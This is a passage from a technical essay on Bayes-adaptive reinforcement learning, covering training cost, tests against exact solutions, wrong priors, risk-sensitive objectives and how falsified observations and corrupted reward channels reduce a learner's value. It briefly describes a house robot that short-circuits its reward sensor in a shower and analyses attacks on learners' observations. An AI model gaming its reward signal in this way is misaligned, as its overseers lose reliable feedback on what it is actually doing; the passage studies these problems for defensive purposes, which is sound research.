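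A belief can also be confidently wrong on an ordinary task. The encoder may give a narrow spread while its predictions keep missing, or all the models in an ensemble may make the same prediction because they learned the same mistake from the same data. Low spread alone is therefore no evidence of accuracy, and the designer has to compare it with the errors. You and Kurniawati warn of the opposite fault, in which training an encoder like VariBAD's produces nearly the same belief for different tasks, so the policy can't adapt to any of them.

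### Training cost and cost per decision

| Method | Before deployment | For each decision |
|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | no training | 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of search in its 2012 benchmark |
| RL² | about 60 hours for a running robot | one pass through the network |
| VariBAD | about 48 hours for the same robot | one pass through the encoder and policy |
| VariBASed | a few hours for small problems | network passes for 8 to 32 particles, up to four steps ahead |
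| GLiBRL | 1 to 50 million simulated steps | a matrix update and one pass through the policy |
| PhyB | grows in proportion to the number of models | one pass through the policy |

The training hours for RL² and VariBAD are rough estimates by Zintgraf and colleagues, and the methods ran on different problems and hardware. If a planner needs one second per decision and a trained network takes almost no time, the planner will have used as much time as 48 hours of training after about 172,800 decisions, or 864 episodes of 200 steps. The planner would be too slow for a robot that acts many times a second, regardless of training time.

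The type of memory also affects how much computation each decision takes. A recurrent network does the same amount of work at every step, however long the history. So do the state-space models that VariBASed uses, which are also quicker to train on long sequences. A transformer has to look back over the stored history, so each decision takes more work as the history grows. GLiBRL's update also takes a fixed amount of work per step, but that amount grows with the square of the number of features. With the 256 reward features used for Meta-World, each step revises a table of 65,536 numbers.

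Training is worthwhile only while the prior stays the same. If an expert revises the likely range of $p$, a planner can use the new prior at its next decision, but a trained network may need many more hours of training on simulated tasks.

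## Checking the agent and its prior

When a planner runs out of time or a network stops improving, the designer doesn't know how far the resulting policy is from the Bayes-optimal one. Even an exact solution is best only on average under the prior, which may be wrong. The agent and its prior therefore need separate tests.

### Problems with a known answer

The most direct way to test an agent is to run it on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The three-step choice between a safe reward of 0.55 and a risky action has a best value of 1.725, which any general-purpose planner should reproduce. Bandits make harder tests, because Gittins indices give the Bayes-optimal choice over an infinite horizon.

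*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* includes a test of this kind for BAMCP. One arm always pays 0.5, the other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and $\gamma=0.95$. The test measures how often BAMCP makes the right choice in 50 runs, for a range of beliefs about the unknown arm. The most useful cases are those where the unknown arm has the lower average payoff but is still the better choice because of what the agent may learn. A planner that ignores the value of information gets these cases wrong. Under a Beta(1,2) belief, for example, the unknown arm's average payoff is only 1/3, but the agent should still try it.

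BAMCP converges to the right choice for every belief, but slowly when the two arms are almost equally good. Under Beta(17,19), the unknown arm averages 0.472 and has a Gittins index of 0.5044, which makes it slightly better than the known arm. Guez, Silver and Dayan put the value of playing it first at 10.088, against 10.0836 for playing the known arm first. The true gap is at most 0.0044, because 10.088 would be exact only if the known arm paid 0.5044. If the returns of single simulations have a standard deviation of 1, each arm needs about 400,000 simulations before a gap of 0.0044 exceeds two standard errors.

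A wrong choice here reduces the return by less than 0.05%, so it is better to score a planner by how much value its choices lose than by how many are wrong.

### What a trained network computes

The same approach works for trained networks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks with exact Bayesian solutions. Ten tasks involved predicting the next observation, and four were two-armed bandits. Over ten training runs per task, the networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

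Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks did the same computation as the Bayesian agent. To predict a coin, a Bayesian agent needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. They trained one mapping from the network's memory to the Bayesian agent's state and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating the network's memory into the Bayesian state worked well, but translating the other way sometimes failed. They suspect that the network stores heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently. Both sequences give the same counts, so no mapping from counts could recover both memories.

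In the bandit tasks, even an untrained network's memory could be translated into the Bayesian state fairly accurately. A large random network tends to have a different memory state for every history, so the counts can be recovered even though the network doesn't use them. Decoding a belief from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network acts on that belief.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the test to harder tasks. They compared RL², which learns from reward alone, with a network that also learns to predict observations and rewards, much as VariBAD does. RL² came close to the best return on most tasks, although its memory matched the exact beliefs less well than the other network's did.

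RL² fell short on two tasks that depend on gathering information. In one, the agent takes a small penalty to listen for a tiger that is behind one of two doors and can move. The other resembles the example of the ten doors and the lever. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5, the other nine give 1, and the reward from an eleventh arm encodes which arm is best. RL² learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained. The predictive network learned the optimal policy.

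Kuo and colleagues also trained both networks on the moving tiger with 70% accurate hints, then tested them with 80% accurate hints. The predictive network scored −15.9 and RL² scored −25.6. RL² had already done worse in the 70% version, so the gap can't all be put down to how well the networks generalise.

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used a check that needs no exact solution. They studied transformers trained to predict the best action from a record of past choices and rewards. In theory, with unlimited data and a large enough network, such a transformer carries out posterior sampling. If it does, sorting the record by reward should not change its action probabilities, and neither should replacing each arm's rewards with others that have the same total. Both changes shifted the probabilities systematically in every setting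 they tested, with 5,000 environments per test.

They also let two variants of the transformer predict their own future rewards. A posterior sampler's future action probabilities, averaged over those predictions, must equal its current ones. Both variants failed almost every test of this property, although one variant's regret on a bandit with normally distributed rewards closely followed that of real posterior sampling. With 5,000 samples, however, the tests can detect tiny differences, so a failure doesn't measure how much return the agent loses.

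The reordering test also suits Bayes-optimal agents in problems like these, since their choices depend only on the counts and the steps left. The test on future action probabilities doesn't suit them, because in the three-step problem the optimal policy is certain to take the risky action first but takes it on the second step only half the time. The designer should test the agent's belief instead. The mean of the belief is 1/2 at the start, and after one try it is 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which again averages 1/2.

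### Return against computing time

When no exact solution is available, the designer can run the same agent with increasing planning budgets and plot its average return. If the curve is still rising at the longest planning time the application allows, the agent would benefit from a faster computer or a more efficient search. A flat curve is as ambiguous as it is in training, since the planner may have converged or may never find the useful action.

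In *Offline Policy-search in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castronovo (2016) complains that most benchmarks in the field ignore limits on computing time. He separates the time available before the agent's first action from the time available before each decision. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues, 2015) describes a benchmark that runs each method with many settings and records both times. Users can then look up the best method within any pair of time limits.

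The ranking depended heavily on those time limits. Before deployment, their own method, OPPS-DS, searches up to 7,407 short formulas for choosing actions and keeps the one with the highest average return in environments drawn from the prior. It did very badly with only a few seconds of preparation, but with a minute or more it was among the best methods on every problem. When there was no time to prepare and very little time per decision, SBOSS was the first method to beat random actions.

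The plotted return should also be the one the agent tries to maximise. The 2012 benchmark of BAMCP measured the undiscounted sum of rewards, although BAMCP planned with $\gamma=0.95$, which gives a reward 100 steps ahead 0.6% of its full weight. Guez, Silver and Dayan chose this measure to allow comparison with earlier work and expected it to put BAMCP at a disadvantage.

### Many environments instead of one maze

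Testing policies in a single environment can rank them in the wrong order. If the risky action gives a reward with probability 0.9, always taking it earns an average of 2.70 over three steps, while the Bayes-optimal policy for the flat prior earns 2.60. But averaged over the flat prior, always taking the risky action earns 1.50, while the Bayes-optimal policy earns 1.725.

Many earlier papers tested their methods on a few hand-picked environments. Castronovo and colleagues point out that researchers who know the hidden transition table may tune their method to it, even unintentionally. Their benchmark instead draws many environments from a distribution and runs every agent once in each. Comparing the agents environment by environment then removes much of the chance variation that comes from sampling environments.

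They gave each agent either the distribution that generated the environments or a flat Dirichlet prior, with a count of one for every conceivable transition. These are the average discounted returns on random versions of the chain and of a 5×5 grid:

| Method | Chain, correct prior | Chain, flat prior | Grid, correct prior | Grid, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 31.1 | 31.7 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
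| ε-greedy | 40.6 | 37.7 | 6.90 | 0.63 |
| Exploration bonus | 41.7 | 38.3 | 6.76 | 0.29 |
| BFS3 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| SBOSS | 35.9 | 38.8 | 4.50 | 0.29 |
| BAMCP | 35.6 | 33.9 | 6.43 | 0.51 |
| OPPS-DS | 42.5 | 39.3 | 7.03 | 1.09 |

Except for random actions, each method's score is its best result across 10 to 77 settings on the same environments, which favours methods with many settings.

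With the correct prior, the best ε-greedy agent on both problems had $\varepsilon=0$. It planned with an estimated model and never explored on purpose, yet it nearly matched the top agent. These two problems are therefore weak tests of whether a planner can value information, and a benchmark meant to test that needs at least one problem like the lever.

BAMCP fell well short of Bayes-optimal on the chain, despite its convergence theorem. When the prior is correct, no method has a higher average return than the Bayes-optimal policy, and OPPS-DS scored about 7 more than BAMCP (the margins of error are 1.9 and 1.3). The best score of any method is therefore a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value, apart from sampling error, and the informed optimum averaged over the same environments is an upper bound.

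Hand-picked tests are still useful when the prior cannot express everything the designer knows. The 2016 journal version of the benchmark paper gives the example of tasks that involve people, for which real trials are more relevant than simulated environments. Computation is another obstacle to testing on many environments. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, find that rigorous benchmarks in reinforcement learning often require a prohibitive amount of it, and they argue for adding another kind of experiment.

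### When the prior is wrong

On the grid, BAMCP's return fell from 6.43 with the correct prior to 0.51 with the flat one. Although vague, the flat prior is badly wrong here because it allows jumps to any cell. The agent has to learn separately for each of 100 state-action pairs that these jumps don't happen, and by then discounting has removed most of the reward.

A confident prior can be wrong without the data revealing it. Suppose the agent in the three-step problem starts with Beta(1,3), which puts the average chance of a win at 0.25. It always chooses safe and earns 1.65. If $p$ is actually 0.9, it could have earned an average of 2.7. The agent never finds out, because every reward it sees is the 0.55 it expected.

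A longer horizon won't necessarily make the agent try the risky action. The Gittins test above implies that with $\gamma=0.95$ the index of Beta(1,3) is at most 0.5, so even an agent with an infinite horizon would never try it.

The prior can also be wrong about how different parts of the environment are connected. Guez, Silver and Dayan tested this on their infinite grid by swapping the column and row priors in one version of BAMCP. Over the first 200 steps in 50 sampled grids, this version collected less reward than the one with the correct prior.

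The swap does not change the predicted chance of a reward in a fresh cell, so checking the agent's first predictions would not reveal the mistake. It appears only after the agent finds a reward. Other cells in the reward's column are then more promising than those in its row, but the agent with the swapped prior expects the opposite and searches along the row.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

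With enough time, a Bayesian agent may recover from a poor prior if the prior gives the truth some weight, which researchers call a "grain of truth". Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that this has little bearing on short tasks, such as recommending a few articles to a new reader. Beta(1,3) gives a 9% chance that $p$ exceeds 0.55, which easily meets the grain-of-truth condition, but the agent still never tries the risky action.

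They measure how wrong a prior is by its *total variation distance* $\varepsilon$ from the true distribution of environments, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. For posterior sampling on a bandit with horizon $H$, using the wrong prior changes the expected return by at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two arms.

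The proof compares an agent that has the right prior with one that has the wrong prior. Averaged over the histories that arise, their beliefs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at any step, so the chance that they act differently at that step is also at most $2\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the chance that they ever act differently is at most $2H\varepsilon$, and the resulting loss is at most $HB$. The expected loss is therefore at most $2H^2\varepsilon B$, which is 2 out of a possible 10 when $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $B=1$. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors, for bandits with far more arms than steps, where the loss does grow like $H^2\varepsilon$.

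The limit on the loss is lower for a planner that is exactly Bayes-optimal under its wrong prior. As noted earlier, shifting a weight of $\varepsilon$ changes the expected return of any fixed policy by at most $\varepsilon$ times the range of possible returns. The planner may overestimate its own policy and underestimate the best one by up to that amount each, so it loses at most twice that amount. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.2 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. This limit doesn't apply to posterior sampling, because it isn't optimal even under its own prior.

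Both limits are averages over the true distribution of environments, so they don't guarantee that an agent with the Beta(1,3) prior will do well in the one environment where $p$ is 0.9.

### Widening, learning and checking the prior

The simplest remedy for an overconfident prior is to widen it. If the agent with Beta(1,3) used the flat prior instead, it would take the risky action until the first failure and earn 2.60 when $p=0.9$, a gain of 0.95. But if $p$ is drawn from Beta(1,3), the same policy earns 1.31, a loss of 0.34. Partial widening may change nothing, since even a prior with 80% of its weight on the flat distribution and 20% on Beta(1,3) keeps the agent on the safe action throughout.

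If the agent will face many related tasks, it can learn the prior from the early ones. Simchowitz and colleagues analyse a learner that explores in some tasks, estimates the prior from the results and then uses it. It has to try the same arm at least twice in a task, because single tries reveal only the prior's average. For example, a single try wins half the time under both Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10), but two tries of the same arm give the same result 67% of the time under Beta(1,1) and 52% under Beta(10,10).

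For independent arms with Beta priors, the number of exploratory tasks needed to estimate the prior grows with the square of the number of arms and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many tasks. If the arms' rewards are normally distributed with unknown correlations, the number of tasks grows with the fourth power of the number of arms. In an experiment with six correlated arms and ten steps per task, a learner that estimated both averages and correlations from 5,000 exploratory tasks eventually performed about as well as posterior sampling with the correct prior. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower performance.

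A third option is to keep the prior and check it against the data. Before deployment, the designer can draw environments from the prior and see whether they look plausible. Most environments drawn from the flat grid prior would let a robot jump across the room. During deployment, the designer can watch for outcomes that the current belief makes very unlikely, provided nobody is falsifying the reports.

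Such checks work only for actions the agent takes, so the designer may have to force it to try others. Under Beta(1,3), three wins in a row have a probability of 1/20, while at $p=0.9$ they happen 73% of the time. Three wins would also raise the agent's mean estimate of $p$ to 0.571, enough to make it prefer the risky action. Under the agent's own prior, the three tries lose an expected 0.9 of reward. They take up the whole task if it has only three steps, but the loss is small if the same $p$ will apply for thousands more. The designer must also accept false alarms, since a correct prior would fail this test one time in twenty.

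### Weighing bad outcomes more heavily

The remedies so far still aim for the highest average return. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards risk, so they ignore how widely returns vary around the average. They are also neutral towards *ambiguity*, meaning that in a new situation they act as if they knew how uncertain they were. For a single bet, such an agent is indifferent between Beta(1,1) and Beta(500,500) beliefs about the chance of winning, while many people would prefer the second because the odds are better known. The paper changes how memory-based agents are trained so that they become sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and demonstrates the effect in basic decision-making experiments.

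*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) keeps the Bayes-adaptive MDP but changes the objective to *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A return can be low because the environment is unfavourable or because of bad luck in a favourable one, and CVaR accounts for both. Rigter's planner combines tree search with Bayesian optimisation, a method for optimising functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate.

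In the three-step problem with a flat prior, the Bayes-optimal policy earns 1.10 half the time, 1.55 with probability 1/6, 2 with probability 1/12 and 3 with probability 1/4. It averages 1.725 overall, but only 1.10 over the worst half of outcomes and 1.58 over the worst 90%. Always choosing the safe action earns a certain 1.65, so an agent that maximises CVaR at either level never tries the risky action.

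That caution lowers the agent's return by 0.075 on average, and the agent learns nothing. It earns 1.65 instead of 2.60 if $p$ is 0.9, as it does with the pessimistic Beta(1,3) prior, and 1.65 instead of 1.30 if $p$ is 0.3. Risk aversion protects an agent against bad outcomes that its prior includes, but makes it less likely to discover that the prior is too pessimistic.

Rigter contrasts this with robust planning, which may give up return in nearly every case to improve a very unlikely one. Robust planning also maximises expected return under the worst model, so it does not account for bad luck in a single run. CVaR avoids both problems, but it relies on the prior to determine which outcomes are the worst 10% and how likely they are. If an optimistic prior gives a disaster almost no weight, a risk-averse agent may hardly take it into account.

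## Using the Bayes-optimal value to measure corruption

When an adversary falsifies a learner's observations and the learner's return drops, part of the loss may occur because the algorithm failed to allow for false reports. The rest is due to information that no longer reaches the learner. The Bayes-optimal value separates the two because it is the highest average return that any learner can earn with a given prior and observation channel. If corrupting the channel lowers this value, no algorithm can recover the difference.

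### Four returns

In this example, the learner faces the three-step choice between a safe 0.55 and a risky action with a flat prior, but sees no payments until the end. After each risky choice, the learner gets only a report of a win or a loss. The adversary flips each report independently with probability $e$, and the learner may or may not know this.

With $e=0.1$, a reported win raises the average of $p$ from 0.5 to 0.633, compared with 0.667 for an honest report. The learner's best policy is still to take the risky action until the first reported loss. In general that policy earns about

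$$1.725-0.317\,e-0.017\,e^2 .$$

Always choosing safe earns 1.650, so once $e$ passes about 0.234, the best learner ignores the reports. It can use them again when $e$ exceeds 0.766, because reports that are usually false are as informative as reports that are usually true.

| Chance of a flip | Informed optimum | Bayes-optimal, honest reports | Bayes-optimal, flips known | Learner that trusts the reports |
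|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.954 | 1.725 | 1.725 | 1.725 |
| 0.1 | 1.954 | 1.725 | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| 0.2 | 1.954 | 1.725 | 1.661 | 1.661 |
| 0.4 | 1.954 | 1.725 | 1.650 | 1.596 |
| 0.5 | 1.954 | 1.725 | 1.650 | 1.563 |
| 1 | 1.954 | 1.725 | 1.725 | 1.392 |

The adversary does not cause the gap of 0.229 between the informed optimum and the honest Bayes-optimal value. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this gap the *minimum Bayesian regret* and treats it as a measure of how hard the problem is, since it doesn't depend on the algorithm.

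The drop from the third column to the fourth is the unavoidable loss from corruption. It reaches 0.075 at $e=0.234$ and stays there until $e=0.766$, since the learner can always take the safe action. The drop from the fourth column to the last is the loss from misreading the channel, which a learner that knew about the flips would avoid.

At $e=0.4$ the three losses are 0.229, 0.075 and 0.054, and they add up to the trusting learner's total regret of 0.358 against the informed optimum. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the version of this sum without an adversary, in which a policy's regret against the informed optimum equals the Bayes-optimal policy's regret plus the policy's shortfall from Bayes-optimal.

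Regret against the informed optimum would be misleading on its own here. At $e=1$ the trusting learner's regret is 0.562, of which 0.333 comes from trusting the reports and none from lost information. At $e=0.2$ its regret is 0.293, and trusting the reports adds nothing to this because a learner that knew about the flips would choose the same actions. A better model of the sensor would therefore reduce regret at $e=1$ but not at $e=0.2$, where the sensor itself has to be improved.

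### Why noise can't raise the value

The fourth column never exceeds the third, and a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s explains why. Suppose a channel $f$ produces report $x$ with probability $f(x\mid\theta)$ when the unknown is $\theta$. A second channel $g$ is a *garbling* of $f$ if

$$g(y\mid\theta)=\sum_x\gamma(y\mid x)\,f(x\mid\theta)$$

for some probabilities $\gamma$ that do not depend on $\theta$. In other words, one can produce $g$'s reports by scrambling $f$'s reports without knowing the truth. By Blackwell's theorem, which Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, review, $f$ is at least as valuable as $g$ in every decision problem exactly when $g$ is a garbling of $f$.

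Randomly flipping reports cannot raise the Bayes-optimal value, because a learner with honest reports could add the same noise itself. It could privately flip each report with probability 0.1 and act only on the results. These would have the same distribution as reports from a channel with 10% flips, so the learner could earn the same 1.693. Since it could also use the honest reports directly, its optimal value is at least 1.693.

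*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also proves the converse. If $g$ is not a garbling of $f$, then $g$ allows some pattern of behaviour that $f$ does not. The patterns possible with $f$ form a convex set, so a plane separates that set from the extra pattern. Using the plane's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which $g$ is strictly better than $f$.

The same trick ranks different amounts of noise. A learner facing 10% flips can turn them into 20% flips by flipping one report in eight itself, so the value at 20% can't be higher than at 10%. Channels that aren't related in this way may have no ranking. Renou and Venel compare a measurement whose error is spread evenly between −1/3 and 1/3 with one whose error is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. If the unknown can be any number, neither measurement is a garbling of the other, and which one is more valuable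 depends on the decision, even though the first has the narrower range of error.

More noise doesn't always lower the value either. Suppose a correct guess between two equally likely possibilities earns 1, and a report is right 75% of the time. The report raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, but a second independent report of the same quality adds nothing. If the two reports agree, the learner's guess stays the same. If they disagree, both possibilities are equally likely again, so switching doesn't help. An adversary who suppresses the second report therefore removes information without lowering the expected payoff.

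### What changes over several steps

Blackwell's theorem covers a single decision, but the notebook argument still works in a Bayes-adaptive MDP when the adversary scrambles each report separately. The two learners choose the same actions with the same probabilities, so the environment responds to them in the same way and their notebooks have the same distribution throughout.

Comparing two arbitrary channels is harder. Renou and Venel point out that imitating the user of another channel means taking that user's actions, which may produce less informative reports on one's own channel. Their condition therefore requires a single scrambling rule that reproduces the other channel's reports while accounting for the rule's own effect on later reports.

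The timing of information also matters. In their introductory example, a person makes the same decision twice and can learn from one of two sources. The early source is right with probability 7/12 before the first decision and adds nothing later. The late source gives no information before the first decision but reveals the truth before the second. With equal weight on both decisions, the late source is better whatever the payoffs. If a correct guess earns 1, the late source yields a total of 1.5 on average, compared with 1.17 for the early source.

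In the safe/risky problem, if every report is accurate but arrives one step late, the value is 1.658, slightly less than the 1.661 when reports arrive on time but one in five is flipped. An adversary that can't falsify reports may therefore do as much damage by delaying them as one that flips some of them.

### Corruption that isn't a garbling

The theorem assumes that the adversary adds noise without using facts the learner lacks. Suppose the adversary knows $p$ and reports a "win" exactly when $p$ is above 0.55, regardless of what happened. Every report may be false, but the first one tells the learner which action is better. The value rises to 1.80, compared with 1.725 under honest reports. An adversary who wants to do harm would avoid this, but one whose false reports depend on the truth can leak information by accident.

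Interference before the sensor is another exception. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and running it earns 1 if it is sound and loses 2 if it is faulty. A sensor always shows green for a sound machine, and green or red with equal probability for a faulty one. After a green light the machine is sound with probability 2/3, so running it earns nothing on average and the sensor is worthless. Suppose an adversary then makes sound machines look faulty to the sensor, and faulty ones look sound. Only sound machines now show red, so a learner that knows about the swap can run the machine only after a red light and earn 0.25 on average.

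In an example from *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), adding noise before the channel raises the expected payoff from 1.40 to 1.45. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (Krishnamurthy, 2018) describes the same effect in terms of matrices. Multiplying in noise after the sensor produces a garbling, but multiplying it in before the sensor may not.

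The theorem also applies only to learners that interpret their channel correctly. Replacing reports that are always false with coin tosses destroys all the information in them, yet it raises the trusting learner's return from 1.392 to 1.563. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) discusses a related result that for each rule in a class of non-Bayesian updating rules, there is a decision problem in which a more informative signal leads to a lower payoff. A trusting learner's return is therefore a poor measure of how much information an attack removed.

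### Two reversible channels and a coin

A learner that knows every report is false can reverse each one and lose nothing. Suppose instead that the adversary tosses a coin once, before the first step, to decide whether to flip every report or none. The learner knows this but doesn't see the result. After two reported wins, $p$ may be high with honest reports or low with flipped ones, and the two cases are equally likely. The learner's expected value of $p$ stays at 0.5 whatever the reports, so it always chooses safe and earns 1.650.

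Either channel alone would have left the value at 1.725, so the loss comes entirely from not knowing which one is in use. The attack in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) relies on this distinction, because an informed victim can reverse a fixed falsification but not a random one.

"The corrupted channel known" therefore means that the learner knows the probabilities the adversary uses, but not the random choices it has made. If the probabilities are also uncertain, the learner needs a prior over channels as well as over dynamics, as in the extension by Ross and colleagues, which adds a second set of counts.

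### Dependence on the prior

One objection is that the measured loss depends on the prior the designer chose. For 10% flips, the unavoidable loss is 0.032 under the flat prior, 0.048 under Beta(½,½) and zero under Beta(10,10). An attack may look harmless only because the prior was so confident that the learner ignores its observations.

The loss is also an average, and it can be negative in a particular environment. If $p$ is actually 0.3, the Bayes-optimal learner earns 1.30 with honest reports and 1.65 when the reports are coin tosses, because the coin tosses stop it from experimenting. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because a learner with honest reports could match the return of a learner with coin-toss reports in every environment. It instead chooses a policy that does better on average but worse at $p=0.3$.

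I don't think this objection is fatal, because we can't say how much information is worth without some view of what the learner might find out. But the designer has to state the prior alongside the loss, and should ideally repeat the calculation with two or three other priors. The designer should also use the same prior for the honest and the corrupted channel. Otherwise the difference includes the effect of changing the prior as well as the effect of the attack.

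### Bounds when nobody can compute the value

The Bayes-optimal value can rarely be computed even when the learner sees every transition, and false reports make the problem harder. In larger problems, a designer therefore has to work with bounds on the value.

A policy's return is still a lower bound on each value, and the informed optimum is still an upper bound, but together they bound the difference between two values only loosely. If the best policies found for the safe/risky problem earned 1.70 with honest reports and 1.66 with 10% flips, the honest value would lie between 1.70 and 1.954, and the corrupted one between 1.66 and 1.954. The unavoidable loss could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.294. The observed gap of 0.04 could arise because the planner copes less well with noisy reports.

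Blackwell's theorem helps tighten the upper bound because it implies that extra information can't lower the learner's value. The designer can therefore solve an easier problem in which the adversary reveals each false report after a few steps, so the learner has to track only the last few uncertain transitions. If the value of this easier problem is below what some policy earns with honest reports, corruption must reduce the value by at least the difference.

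### Worst-case comparators

An adversary may also observe the learner's policy and adapt the attack to it, in which case no fixed probabilities describe the channel. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker responds. The victim picks the policy that has the highest return against the most damaging response. No permitted attack can then reduce its return below the value of the game.

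If an adversary in the safe/risky problem sees the policy and then chooses any fixed flip probability up to 0.1, the learner can guarantee an average of 1.693 under the flat prior, the same as when it knows that the probability is 0.1. If the adversary may choose any probability up to 1, the guarantee falls to 1.650, which the learner can achieve by always choosing safe. No policy can guarantee more, because it would have to average more than 1.650 against both honest and fully flipped reports. It would then also average more than 1.650 when a coin toss decides which of the two the learner faces, and no policy can do that.

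A Bayesian learner with a prior over channels may behave differently. If it thinks the adversary flips either every report or none, it should still try the risky action as long as it puts the probability of flipping below 22.5%. It earns 1.725 if the reports are not flipped, while the worst-case planner earns 1.650 regardless. The better choice depends on whether that probability is well founded. It may be for a faulty sensor with a known failure rate, but an intelligent adversary can learn that the victim considers an attack unlikely and then attack.

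The worst-case value isn't easier to compute. McMahan and colleagues show that the defence problem is NP-hard to solve, even approximately, when the adversary can attack observations. They give efficient methods for many cases without observation attacks, but only for defences that don't use the history, and a learner has to use it.

Other worst-case comparators also drop the prior over environments. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) studies *minimax regret*, the smallest regret against the informed optimum that a policy can guarantee in every environment, and derives bounds on it from bounds on Bayesian regret. The two are related because a policy's average regret under any prior can't exceed its regret in the worst environment.

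If the reports are coin tosses, the best average regret under the flat prior is 0.304 (1.954 − 1.650), so the minimax regret is at least 0.304. A harsher prior gives a better bound. With a 55% chance that $p=1$ and a 45% chance that $p=0$, the best average regret is 0.743. A learner that chooses the risky action 45% of the time has a regret of at most 0.743 for every $p$, so this is the minimax regret. With honest reports, taking the risky action until it first fails keeps regret to 0.55 or less. By this measure too, corruption causes an unavoidable loss of at least 0.19.

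### When the reward itself may be false

All these calculations assume a limit on what the adversary can do. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens without one. In its *corrupt reward MDP*, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The corruption need not come from an adversary. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

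If the true rewards can be any values between 0 and 1 and the corruption function can be any function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and its true returns over $t$ steps in the two environments add up to $t$. Suppose the best policy would earn 10 over ten steps and the worst would earn 0. An agent that earns 7 in one environment has a regret of 3 there, but it earns 3 in the mirror image and has a regret of 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any agent, so no agent can guarantee a regret below 5.

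The coin that determined whether reports were honest or flipped worked the same way, because a high $p$ with honest reports produces the same observations as a low $p$ with flipped ones. Under a prior that gives both members of every such pair equal weight, observed rewards don't help the agent choose actions. Every policy has expected value $t/2$, so the Bayes-optimal value is also $t/2$.

Everitt and colleagues then add simplifying assumptions: only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Even so, a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected *true* reward can still have a worst-case regret per step that approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

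In the construction, the agent looks at every state and settles on the one that looks best given its prior and the observed rewards. In another environment with the same observed rewards, that state has the lowest true reward and a different state has the highest. This requires only two corrupt states. More exploration doesn't help, because each state's reward is visible only from that state, and a corrupt state gives the same false reading every time.

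This agent is Bayes-optimal under its own prior, so its shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value is zero even though its regret in the bad environment is almost as high as possible. A small shortfall means the agent makes good use of its prior and its observations, but it isn't evidence that either is good enough for the task.

Everitt and colleagues propose *quantilisation*, which can limit the damage from corruption by having the agent pick at random among states with high observed rewards. If five states have observed rewards of at least 0.8 and at most one of them is corrupt, a random choice earns at least $\tfrac45\times0.8=0.64$ per step on average. An agent that always picks the state with the highest observed reward could end up in the corrupt state and earn almost nothing.

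Better feedback can solve the problem. In *decoupled* reinforcement learning, as Everitt and colleagues call it, the agent can learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state, for example from a human evaluation. If at most $q$ states give false readings, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, since most of those $2q$-plus readings must be correct. If every state meets one of these conditions, the Bayesian agent's regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

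However, the guaranteed learning time can be very long. The bound is $4DA^{2D}S^3$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. With ten states, two actions and $D=5$, that is about 20 million steps. In the proof, the agent wanders at random, and an agent that travelled directly to the states it needed would take far fewer steps.

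## What published attacks cost learners

Most papers on attacks against reinforcement learners report the damage as lost return or regret. Some compare the victim with an agent that knows the true dynamics, and others compare it with the same policy without an attack. Hardly any papers separate avoidable from unavoidable loss.

### Hiding the dynamics

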